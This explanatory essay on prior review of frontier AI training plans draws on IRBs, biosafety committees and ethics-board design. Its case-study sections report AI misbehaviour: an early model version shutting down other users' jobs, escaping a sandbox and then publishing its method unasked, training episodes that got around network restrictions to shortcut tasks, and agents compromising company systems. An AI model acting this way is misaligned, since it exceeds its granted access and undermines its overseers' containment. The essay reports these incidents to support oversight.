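# Independent review and prior guidance for frontier AI development

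## What it means to review AI development before it begins

Independent review of frontier AI development means that people outside a project examine its research and training plans before the work begins. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that build them. The idea of prior review comes from older fields. In the United States, a researcher who wants to try a treatment on patients usually needs prior approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects. Companies that build nuclear power plants must argue in writing, with evidence, that the plant will be acceptably safe. AI developers mostly start work without outside approval, and outsiders tend to see a model only once it exists, often shortly before the public does.

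### From idea to release

A model starts as a research idea, such as a new source of data or a new way of scoring answers. Researchers try the idea on small models, and if it works, they add it to the plan for a training run, a continuous process that often lasts weeks or months. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that companies do a lot of planning and internal checking before starting such a long and expensive process. An outside reviewer would therefore have plans and records of internal checks to read before the run begins.

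In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. The developer then shapes its behaviour in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning (RL) runs. In an RL run, the model performs a task, such as writing code or operating a computer. A grader scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model towards higher scores. Developers save and test snapshots of the model during training.

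The developer next uses the model internally, in its own research and operations, and may then release it. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview, described in its *System Card* (2026), into widespread internal use on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, after its staff had worked with versions of it for six weeks, and gave it only to selected partners, for defending software against attack.

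An outsider could come in at any of these stages, with different material to examine and different things left to change.

| Stage | What a reviewer could examine | What a reviewer could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | A proposal, perhaps some small experiments | Whether to pursue it, and with what precautions |
| Training plan | Planned data, computation, RL tasks, security and tests | Almost everything, including whether to start |
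| Pre-training | Early snapshots, compared with the developer's forecasts | Whether to continue, and when to stop for tests |
| RL run | Transcripts of what the model does | The tasks, the scoring, the model's access to networks |
| Internal use | A working model and its test results | Who uses it, with what permissions and monitoring |
| Release | A finished model and a record of its internal use | Safeguards, customers and timing |

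Further down the table, reviewers have better evidence but less room to act on it. Strictly speaking, only the stages in the top two rows come before the work begins. But an RL run or a period of internal use is also new work with its own risks, and a reviewer can examine the plan for it before it starts.

### Four procedures and three powers

Prior review means that people outside the project examine a plan before the work begins. Prior guidance is advice given at the same point, which the developer may decline to follow. Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped plan, with its predictions and tests, before anyone knows the results. Nobody has to approve the plan, but readers can later compare what the developer predicted with what happened. Notification means telling a government about a planned or current training run, without asking permission.

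One project could involve all of them. Suppose a company plans an RL run to make a model better at finding flaws in software. It could notify a government that the run will start in March, pre-register a forecast of how well the model will be able to break into computers, ask outside security experts for guidance on isolating the training machines, and submit the full plan to a review board.

If the outsiders dislike the plan, they may have the power to advise, to delay or to refuse. An advisory committee can only advise, and its influence depends on whether the developer listens or anyone else hears its advice. A body with the power to delay can hold the work for a fixed period, or until the developer answers its questions, but the developer may eventually go ahead. A body with the power to refuse can stop the work for as long as it remains unpersuaded.

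Under the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs IRBs, a board may approve a study, require changes or disapprove it (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). It may also suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. Officials of the university or hospital may block a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. When the board disapproves a study, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. Low-risk studies can go through a quicker procedure, in which one or more experienced members may approve a plan but only the full board may turn it down.

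Governments could acquire such powers over AI gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with notification of planned frontier training runs. Regulators might later require a risk assessment before each run, such as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe). Eventually, they might require advance approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Notification does not itself stop a run, but regulators need to know that a run is planned before they can ask for a safety case.

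### Why IRBs miss most AI development

IRBs exist to protect the people whom researchers study, and training an AI model usually doesn't involve studying people. This makes them less suited to reviewing AI development, even though they already review research plans in advance and can refuse them.

The Common Rule applies to research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it often does not cover a company that trains a model with its own money. Much of the remaining AI development falls outside the rule because of how it defines a human subject. The definition covers a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Pre-training uses text written by a vast number of people, but much of that text is public, and the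 developer is not trying to learn about the writers.

In July 2022, the US health department's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) approved guidance that addressed AI research, which the department later published. The committee concluded that an AI study would need review only if it used private data, the investigator could readily identify the people in the data, and no other privacy regime, such as the one for medical records, already covered it. Even then, the committee expected review boards to treat the study as minimal risk and probably to waive consent. It described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

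Bringing more AI projects before IRBs would not be enough, because the rule also restricts what a board may weigh. Boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among its risks. A board reviewing the plan for a model that could help design weapons would have to set aside that danger, the main reason for reviewing the plan. SACHRP objected that a board may count benefits to society at large but not harms to it.

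Harm that the research itself does to bystanders is a less settled matter. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* recommends that boards identify and try to minimise risks to living people whom a study endangers, even if they are not its subjects. A training run in which a model attacked somebody else's computers would fit that description far better than misuse years later. But the recommendation concerns studies that already come before an IRB, and most training runs never do.

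Some AI work comes before an ethics review board. NIH, the US medical research agency, tells its investigators that a project under Food and Drug Administration rules can need review even when it is only training a model on de-identified data, for instance if the model is meant to detect who might develop a disease. Other AI research collects data directly from human participants. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, and found that roughly 9% involved original human data. About 26% of those reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI), though some authors may have had a review without mentioning it.

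Frontier developers also pay people to compare a model's answers and to try to provoke it into behaving badly. McKee notes that people dispute whether these workers count as research participants. If they did, an IRB could oversee their consent, pay and exposure to disturbing material, but it would still have no particular reason to examine what the finished model could do.

### Why a check at release comes late

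Most outside testing of frontier models has taken place shortly before release, much as cars are crash-tested before they are sold. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains that, while a car in the factory endangers few people outside it, a powerful model can do harm before release because thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still considers testing before release necessary, but such testing can't prevent harms that have already happened. Training is also harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a model from the public, but somebody can steal the trained model as long as it exists.

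Internal use also raises concerns of its own. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and possibly never to release some of them. As Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a company may internally run a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request, and may let a model change code or launch training runs. Customers, journalists and independent researchers, who notice faults in public products, do not see this internal use. Models used internally also help to build their successors, so decisions about internal use affect what reaches the public later.

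Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. Signs of strong capability during training worried Anthropic enough to hold the model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours of testing, the first time it had done this with any model. Staff ran about a dozen sets of checks and replayed a week of real internal coding requests, while security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

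The worst behaviour appeared after the 24-hour check. An early version of the model was asked to end one evaluation job and shut down all similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Another was told during a test to escape from a sealed-off computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It concluded that the check had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use, and that the short window had drawn attention to the most blatant failures.

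This was a company reviewing itself, so it is weak evidence of how outsiders would have done, but it does show that a check can come well before release and still miss important problems. Some of the problems had begun before that check. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions, usually to download data that would let it shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Only a review of the plan for the RL run could have dealt with that risk in advance, by examining how well the training machines were sealed off.

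### Secrets and forecasts

Earlier review runs into two recurring difficulties. First, reviewers need information that companies guard. A useful submission would have to cover the expected capabilities and risks, the security arrangements and the planned tests. Competitors could exploit what it disclosed about capabilities and risks, and thieves could exploit the security details. Companies also have a legal reason for caution, because a trade secret is protected only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Second, regulators who want to compel disclosure must already know that there is something to ask about. Kwon and Casper call this circular because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

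The other difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by defining frontier models to include those that *could* have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do. It suggests the amount of computation as an initial way to identify such models, and describes risk assessment before training as a practice at an early stage. Forecasting has improved since, but the Mythos case is not encouraging. Anthropic added its new check because of what it saw during training, and even after they had a working model, its staff did not foresee the worst incidents.

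Poor forecasts and company secrecy make each other worse. The best material for a forecast is probably a company's own small-scale experiments and results from earlier models, which are also what it least wants to share. A reviewer who sees only a summary will forecast badly, and a company that expects a poor forecast has less reason to share more.

Reviewers can avoid part of the forecasting problem by making approval provisional. A board could approve a run up to a certain point, name the test results that would require a pause, and review the run again when those results arrive. IRBs already work somewhat like this. Investigators must normally get approval for changes before making them, and the board revisits many riskier studies at least once a year. Provisional approval helps with surprises that show up in tests, but not with those that show up only in use.

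### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the case for prior review rests on argument, which can identify a risk and a remedy but cannot measure how often the remedy works. Medicine and biology have long records of how review boards work and fail, though a drug trial and a training run can go wrong in different ways and harm different people. Trials and comparisons can measure the effects of ethics review or pre-registration, mostly in academic research. Legal texts establish what a company must do, but not whether it complies. Case reports describe real decisions inside companies, often as the companies themselves present them. Technical tests can show that a method of protecting secrets works, but not that a developer would agree to use it.

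Observation inside AI companies comes closest to reviewing development before it begins, and it is very new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. However, they studied existing models, not plans for future ones.

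There is little direct evidence on prior review, partly because so few prior reviews have taken place and partly because the companies hold most of the records. More reviews and better access to the records would ease both problems. Even then, if a board stopped a training run, nobody would find out what the model would have done.

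## Arguments for prior review and designs for a review board

### The case for acting early

A training plan is easiest to change before training starts. If a reviewer asks for an RL run to take place on machines with no internet connection, engineers might need a week to arrange it beforehand, but once the run has started the developer may have to repeat it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, estimated that training the most capable models of the time cost over $100 million, and projected that a single run would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A company that has spent that much also has a strong reason to use the model, whatever the tests show.

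Even a review of the plan comes after some of the spending. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A board could change what the company does with those computers, but it could hardly stop the company from using them.

Some mistakes cannot be corrected, and some of these, such as letting a model's weights be stolen, can happen before release. Attacks by the model itself can also happen before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. A reviewer who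 saw the plan beforehand could at least have asked what the agents could reach and who would read the logs, though those questions are easy to think of in hindsight.

Developers also collect much of the reward if a risky run succeeds, but strangers share the harm if it goes badly. Competition adds to the problem because each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so they may all move faster than any of them thinks wise.

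These arguments support different kinds of review. An internal committee or some prior guidance might be enough if the aim is only to catch mistakes at little expense. If the harm could be irreversible, someone needs the power to refuse approval. If it could fall on people outside the company, the reviewers should not be company employees, and the rules should also bind competitors so that a careful company isn't put at a disadvantage.

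### Four objections

Reviewers will struggle to judge a plan when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations pre-register their research plans with a verification authority, but concedes that predicting the downstream effects of research is "inherently difficult".

Reviewers can ask many useful questions that need no such prediction, such as how well the developer guards the weights, what the model can reach over the network, and who has the authority to halt the run. The developer should know the answers on the first day. For questions that do depend on prediction, *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer estimate in advance how the model's abilities will grow, so that tests at checkpoints during training can show how predictable the run is. If the estimates are badly wrong, the developer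 learns early that it does not understand what it is building. This approach works well for training runs but less well for research ideas, because a published technique has no checkpoints and other people decide what to do with it.

Delay is a drawback of prior review. According to *Certified Safe*, the US Food and Drug Administration has six to ten months to decide on a new drug. A frontier developer that waited that long before each run would soon fall behind the frontier. But AI review need not take that long. *Certified Safe* predicts few applications, because a compute threshold would exempt all but the largest runs, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automating the early screening. Software could quickly flag a plan that mentions a restricted technique, though it would probably be worse at catching an idea that nobody had thought to restrict.

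A deadline would also help, provided the rules settle what happens when the board misses it. A company could proceed without a decision if the work may then start, but a slow board could block a project without giving a reason if the work must wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. They worry about "review debt", which grows when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last.

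A board may also come to serve the company it reviews, a problem known as capture. Some of the best evidence on capture comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the permitted level, although true emissions were typically higher. The researchers then changed the audit market for some of the plants to give auditors a reason to be accurate. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

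In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that AI evaluators face a similar temptation to soften their criticism, because they need a developer's cooperation to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay reviewers from a fund that all the companies contribute to. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any one payment model, because there is so little evidence.

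The Gujarat experiment suggests that such reforms can work, but it applies only partly to AI review. An inspector can check a plant's reported emissions by measuring them again, but no similar measurement can show whether a training plan was too dangerous, so it would be harder to reward a reviewer for being right.

Finally, strict review in one place may push work to another country or to activities the review doesn't cover. A company could use a model internally without approval, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main challenges of enforcement. It could also get more of a model's ability from RL, or from letting the finished model compute for longer on each answer. A threshold that counts only pre-training would miss both methods, which Brundage and colleagues note have grown in importance.

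Of the four objections, the one about rivals has the weakest answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. The best reply is that few organisations have the money and chips for frontier training, which makes it easier to cover them all. *Certified Safe* urges research on tracking large-scale computation for this reason. This reply gets weaker as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. The board's decisions also matter, because a competitor may carry out a project that the board refuses, but there is less reason for the work to move if the board only gets the developer to add precautions.

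### A company ethics board

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier go through the choices a company faces when it sets up a board to reduce the risks of its work. They describe options more often than they recommend one, because they think most of the choices depend on the company.

The board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, or review how the company manages them. It could also interpret the company's ethical principles and protect whistleblowers. Much of this work concerns finished models. The duties useful for prior review are advising on research priorities and ruling on whether a new research project would break the company's principles. Schuett and colleagues suggest that events such as the upcoming deployment of a new model could trigger a special meeting. A company could also make the start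 of a large training run a trigger.

An internal board consists of employees. It gets information easily and understands how the company works, but management can disband it, and its members have little protection if they argue with their employer. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding. It is more independent and could serve several developers, but it takes longer to learn what is happening inside each one. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to an external board, because it would limit what they can do.

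Even a binding contract does not let the board force the company to obey a ruling, though the company may owe compensation if it ignores one. Compensation is a poor remedy for a training run whose effects nobody can reverse. The contract might also let the company's directors override the board, for example by the same voting majority that the board reached. A board with no legal force can still publish its objections or resign, and employees and shareholders may support it.

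The board's success can depend on who its first members are, and Schuett and colleagues think a special formation committee will often be the best way to choose them. If the board then appoints its own new members, the company can't gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and a member's vote on a case should never be that reason. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, most boards with known membership had roughly 10 to 20 members, and none of the external boards seemed to require full-time work. A member who works an hour or two a week can hardly follow a complicated training plan, but most people who could follow one already have demanding jobs. Schuett and colleagues would look for technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that reviews training plans would also need people who know computer security.

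Voting rules can determine the outcome of a case. On a board of ten, a majority of all the members is six, but if the rules count only those present and seven turn up, four votes are enough. If a decision instead takes seven votes out of ten, any four members can stop a project when the votes are needed to approve it, or let it through when they are needed to refuse it. Requiring a large majority is therefore cautious or lax depending on whether the project goes ahead when the board fails to reach that majority.

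Absences and abstentions matter for the same reason. Schuett and colleagues propose that members abstain when they have a conflict of interest, so a board with many ties to the company could be unable to refuse anything. The notice required for meetings also matters, because some training runs would start and finish in eight weeks. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, gives its members at least that much notice of an in-person meeting, though it can call a remote one in two days.

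The board also needs money, most likely from the company. To keep the company from threatening to cut the budget, Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect arrangement, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Getting information is harder, because the company might, deliberately or not, leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. The board can compare management's reports with those of internal auditors, outside experts and trusted employees, but a part-time board may not have time to do this.

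### A committee modelled on biosafety

Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, borrows from the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments with altered genetic material and grew out of scientists' own worries about such work in the 1970s. Biologists sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, and the riskier ones get closer scrutiny. Jordan proposes tighter categories for AI than those of institutional review boards, which are loose enough that different boards can make very different demands of similar studies.

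The AI committee would assess only the harm a project might do to people, animals, the natural world or national security, not the project's methods or the value of AI research in general. Risk group 1 covers systems that pose no threat to human welfare or decision-making, such as software that adapts a game to its player. Risk group 4 covers systems that could do irreparable harm and for which countermeasures are far off, such as a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control. The level of review would depend on the risk group and the setting.

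| Review required | Risk groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exempt | A teaching demonstration on a system with no network connection |
| Notice to the committee | 1 | Taking apart an existing system in a laboratory to see how it works |
| Committee approval | 2 | First tests of an autonomous product, away from people and animals |
| Approval by the committee and an IRB or animal research committee, with federal advice | 2 and 3 | A pilot study with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting |
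| Committee review, with federal advice on containment | 3 | Running a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Committee and federal review | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system without a dependable off switch |

Group 3 appears in three rows, so a developer could get a lighter review by keeping a system in a controlled setting. That is a sensible incentive, and it would apply to isolating training machines.

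The committee would have at least seven human members, including experts in AI and at least one person from outside the institution. As AI becomes more capable, Jordan would add a member to represent it. A designated official would be responsible for the institution's compliance. Researchers would submit a form that describes the team, the system, the expected risks and benefits, the duration and location of the work, network access, security, conflicts of interest and plans for publication. They would also declare whether others could use the research to cause harm. A frontier developer would need to add the planned amount of computation, the system's expected abilities and the test results that would lead it to pause.

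Biosafety is an imperfect model for AI, because a biologist usually knows which organism they are working with. An AI project's risk group would have to start as an estimate, perhaps based on the previous model, and change as test results came in. The categories are also dated. Group 2 includes autocorrect and software for medical diagnosis, and group 3 includes machines that form emotional bonds with people. A language model that can break into computer networks doesn't resemble any of these. The declaration about harmful uses should identify it, and Jordan would prefer that such projects go to the federal committee.

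Jordan also warns of faults in older review boards, including rigid procedures, packed membership and too few resources. Some researchers start to evade the rules when they have no proper way to appeal.

### Inside the company, outside it or in government

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined who carries out audits in nine high-risk regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI. However, the study did not measure how well each arrangement works, so it does not show whether governments chose well. Its comparison of different kinds of auditor, together with the board structures that Schuett and colleagues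 describe, suggests the following strengths and weaknesses.

| Where the board sits | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Low, since members work for it | Detailed knowledge of its models | Easy | Usually only advice |
| Outside, under contract | Higher, but the board may go easy on the company to keep the contract | Specialists, who can learn from several companies | Whatever the contract allows | Possibly binding, with compensation for a breach |
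| In government | Potentially highest, under public scrutiny | Has to be built up, often slowly | Legal powers and security clearances | Can refuse with the force of law |

Access is a particular weakness of outside boards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing it. A contract could guarantee access to plans as well as models, but the company would have to negotiate it with people who might later criticize the company.

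All three kinds of board would compete for the same few experts. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and METR had between 21 and 50 employees. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. Reviewing plans would add to that work.

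A government may also fail to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

A government board, with the developer's own engineers available to explain the work, still looks best for reviewing plans that could seriously harm outsiders. Where no law provides for such a board, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. As far as they could tell, no frontier company had yet named an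 outsider with the power to stop any of its actions.

### An illustrative review gate

The value of a review board depends partly on how often it is right. In a hypothetical example, a board reviews 100 proposals, 2 of which are dangerous. It stops 80% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. On average, it therefore stops 1.6 dangerous proposals (80% of 2) and 4.9 harmless ones (5% of 98). About three quarters of the proposals it stops are harmless, because harmless proposals far outnumber dangerous ones.

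That sounds bad, but it does not settle the matter. Let *H* be the average harm that a dangerous project would do, minus any good it would do. Let *L* be the value lost when the board stops a harmless project, and *D* the cost of delay to each of the 100 projects. Leaving aside the board's own running costs, it is worth having if:

1.6 × *H* > 4.9 × *L* + 100 × *D*

Suppose that stopping a harmless project loses $100 million. The 4.9 wrongful stops then cost $490 million, and delay is added on top.

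| Delay cost per project | Total cost of the board's errors and delay | Harm per dangerous project at which the board breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $490 million | $306 million |
| $1 million | $590 million | $369 million |
| $10 million | $1.49 billion | $931 million |
| $50 million | $5.49 billion | $3.43 billion |

The board fails in every row if a typical dangerous project would do $200 million of damage, but passes easily in every row if it would do $100 billion. So two people who agree completely about how review boards work could still disagree about whether to have one, because they disagree about *H*.

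Delay affects every project, so once it costs more than $4.9 million per project, its total cost exceeds that of all the wrongful stops. This is the argument for sorting projects by risk, as Jordan does. In the row with a $10 million delay, if a quick first look sends only 20 proposals to the full board, including both dangerous ones, the break-even harm falls from $931 million to about $181 million. But if the quick look misses one of the two dangerous projects, reviewing everything becomes the better policy once the harm per dangerous project exceeds about $1.5 billion.

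The objections to early review also change the numbers. If half of the dangerous projects the board stops go ahead elsewhere, the break-even harm in that row doubles to nearly $1.9 billion. If only one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, it rises to almost $19 billion. Capture of the board would lower the 80% figure, and poor forecasts could worsen both error rates.

However, the example leaves out much of the good a board might do. Real boards can ask for changes, which are usually less burdensome than a refusal, and developers may drop their worst ideas before submitting them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of projects stopped.

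The 80% and 5% rates depend on whether board members read the long documents, notice what is missing from them and vote against a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Only the records of real boards, not arguments or charters, could show how often members do this.

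## The record of prior review in medicine and biology

Boards in medicine and biology have reviewed research plans for about half a century, so their records give some idea of how often reviewers cause delay, disagree with each other and catch real dangers. Most of the data come from institutional review boards (IRBs).

### How a study gets past an IRB

An investigator first writes a protocol, which sets out the study's purpose, how the team will choose participants, what it will do to them, and how it will obtain their consent and protect their data. The institutional review board sorts protocols by risk. Some are exempt, low-risk ones go through a quicker procedure, and the rest go to a meeting of the full board, which has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution.

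As Jordan explains, the board asks whether the investigator has minimised the risks, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, whether participants are chosen fairly, and whether they will give informed consent. Investigators who skip the review risk a finding of misconduct, and journals may reject or retract their papers.

Much of this system is a response to scandal, so reviewers had a clear idea of what they were trying to prevent. In Tuskegee, Alabama, US government researchers watched syphilis progress in Black men for 40 years, and nobody outside the study evaluated it.

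### Delay and disagreement

Studies run at many hospitals provide the best evidence, because many boards review the same protocol. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports on one low-risk study that was submitted to 43 clinics for US veterans and designed to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites granted expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days (median 286). About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for any change of procedure or substance. Most of the other sites that returned it wanted different wording in the consent form.

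*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a study meant to improve the quality of care at 14 sites. Local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, perhaps because they read the regulations differently. The boards then took an average of only 14 days to approve the study. They disagreed about how to handle it. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites required documented consent.

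*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports that when researchers sent two protocols to 35 boards, the median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, and times ranged from 0 to 139 days. Boards with clear, helpful websites were no faster than boards with bad ones. Staffing seems to matter more. Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, analysed over 8,000 applications, which included contracts and insurance checks as well as ethics reviews. The ratio of staff to work, the complexity of the study, its source of funding and the number of additional reviews all affected how long a study waited to start.

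Boards may also get faster with experience. Local boards took 5 to 17 weeks to approve the pilot of a Canadian register of children in weight-management programmes after the coordinating centre had approved it. According to *The CANadian Pediatric Weight management Registry (CANPWR)*, the same sites approved the full study in 2 to 10 weeks. A board that had already reviewed one of a developer's training runs might likewise need less time for the next.

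An unpredictable wait could be worse for an AI company than a long one, because the company can schedule its chips and staff around a review that always takes 60 days but not around one that might take a day or four months.

Some disagreement between boards is reasonable because hospitals and their patients differ, but much of it is not. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* notes that repeated local review can leave patients at different hospitals with different consent forms for no ethical reason. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single board. That saves time, but nobody would know whether the single board was the one that would have exempted the veterans' study or the one that would have rejected it. A national AI board could guard against this by giving a sample of plans to two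 panels that don't confer and publishing how often they disagree.

### Whether IRBs prevent harm

In 1996 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, concluded that oversight appeared to have made serious abuses less likely. It thought the visible activity of local boards had made researchers more aware of ethical standards and deterred some from mistreating people. But it found little data that measured the effect directly.

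Later work has not filled the gap. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies on topics such as delay, cost and consistency, but none that measured whether the boards protected participants. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that the health department oversees about 2,300 US boards but inspects few of them. One of its agencies aims to make three or four routine inspections a year, and at that rate it would need centuries to visit every board. The department had not determined how many inspections it needed, and GAO recommended that it examine whether the boards are effective.

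It is hard to measure how much harm review boards prevent. Review is compulsory for most of the riskiest studies, so there is no similar group of unreviewed studies to compare them with. Serious harm is rare, and a board's greatest effect may be to deter researchers from submitting some proposals at all. Medical culture, lawsuits and journalism also changed over the same decades, so the boards can't account for all of the decline in abuses.

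The figures for delay and disagreement therefore apply to AI better than any claim about safety does. They describe committees of busy people reading long documents, and an AI board would be the same kind of committee. Anyone setting up such a board could record from the first day what each plan looked like before and after review, which medicine didn't do.

### From Asilomar to local biosafety committees

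In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some wanted to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

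NIH had already created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which held its first meeting immediately after Asilomar. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set precautions for the others. Local committees, later known as institutional biosafety committees, reviewed work at each institution. The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they didn't bind private companies. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

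Scientists then tested the danger they had feared. A team at NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The virus alone infected mice easily, but the bacteria carrying its DNA almost never caused an infection. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and several times in the next few years, until most experiments needed only local approval, or none. A proposal to make the guidelines voluntary failed in 1982.

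No known epidemic has come from this research. The precautions may be part of the reason, but the mouse experiments suggest that most of the work was never very dangerous. Biologists worked under restrictions that they turned out not to need. They could not have known that in 1975, and they lifted many of the restrictions within a decade.

The national committee went on to review plans to put altered genes into patients and discussed them in public. It lost its power to approve trials in 1997 and became purely advisory. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial that the committee had already reviewed. NIH then found that researchers using the same kind of virus had properly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The committee had been reviewing new trials without knowing how earlier ones were going. An AI board would have the same problem if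 developers didn't have to report incidents in training and internal use. NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019, by which time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and local committees were duplicating its work.

The local committees still exist, and Jordan counted 1,362 registered with NIH in 2019. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules to a wider range of biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research". A summary from NIH (2026) describes the main changes.

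| Subject | Current guidelines | Draft of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Also natural human pathogens and toxins, but no longer modified plants |
| Low-risk experiments | Committees may not delegate a review | One or a few members may approve listed types |
| Weaker containment | NIH must approve | The committee decides for risk group 2, and NIH for first requests in groups 3 and 4 |
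| Accidents | Significant ones go to NIH, some immediately | Fewer go to NIH, but institutions publish every report |
| Status of the committee | Registration, with yearly updates | A written assurance that NIH approves every four years |

Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not issued a final version yet. The draft is a useful template for AI rules because it reduces reviewers' workload on routine work and gives the public more information when something goes wrong.

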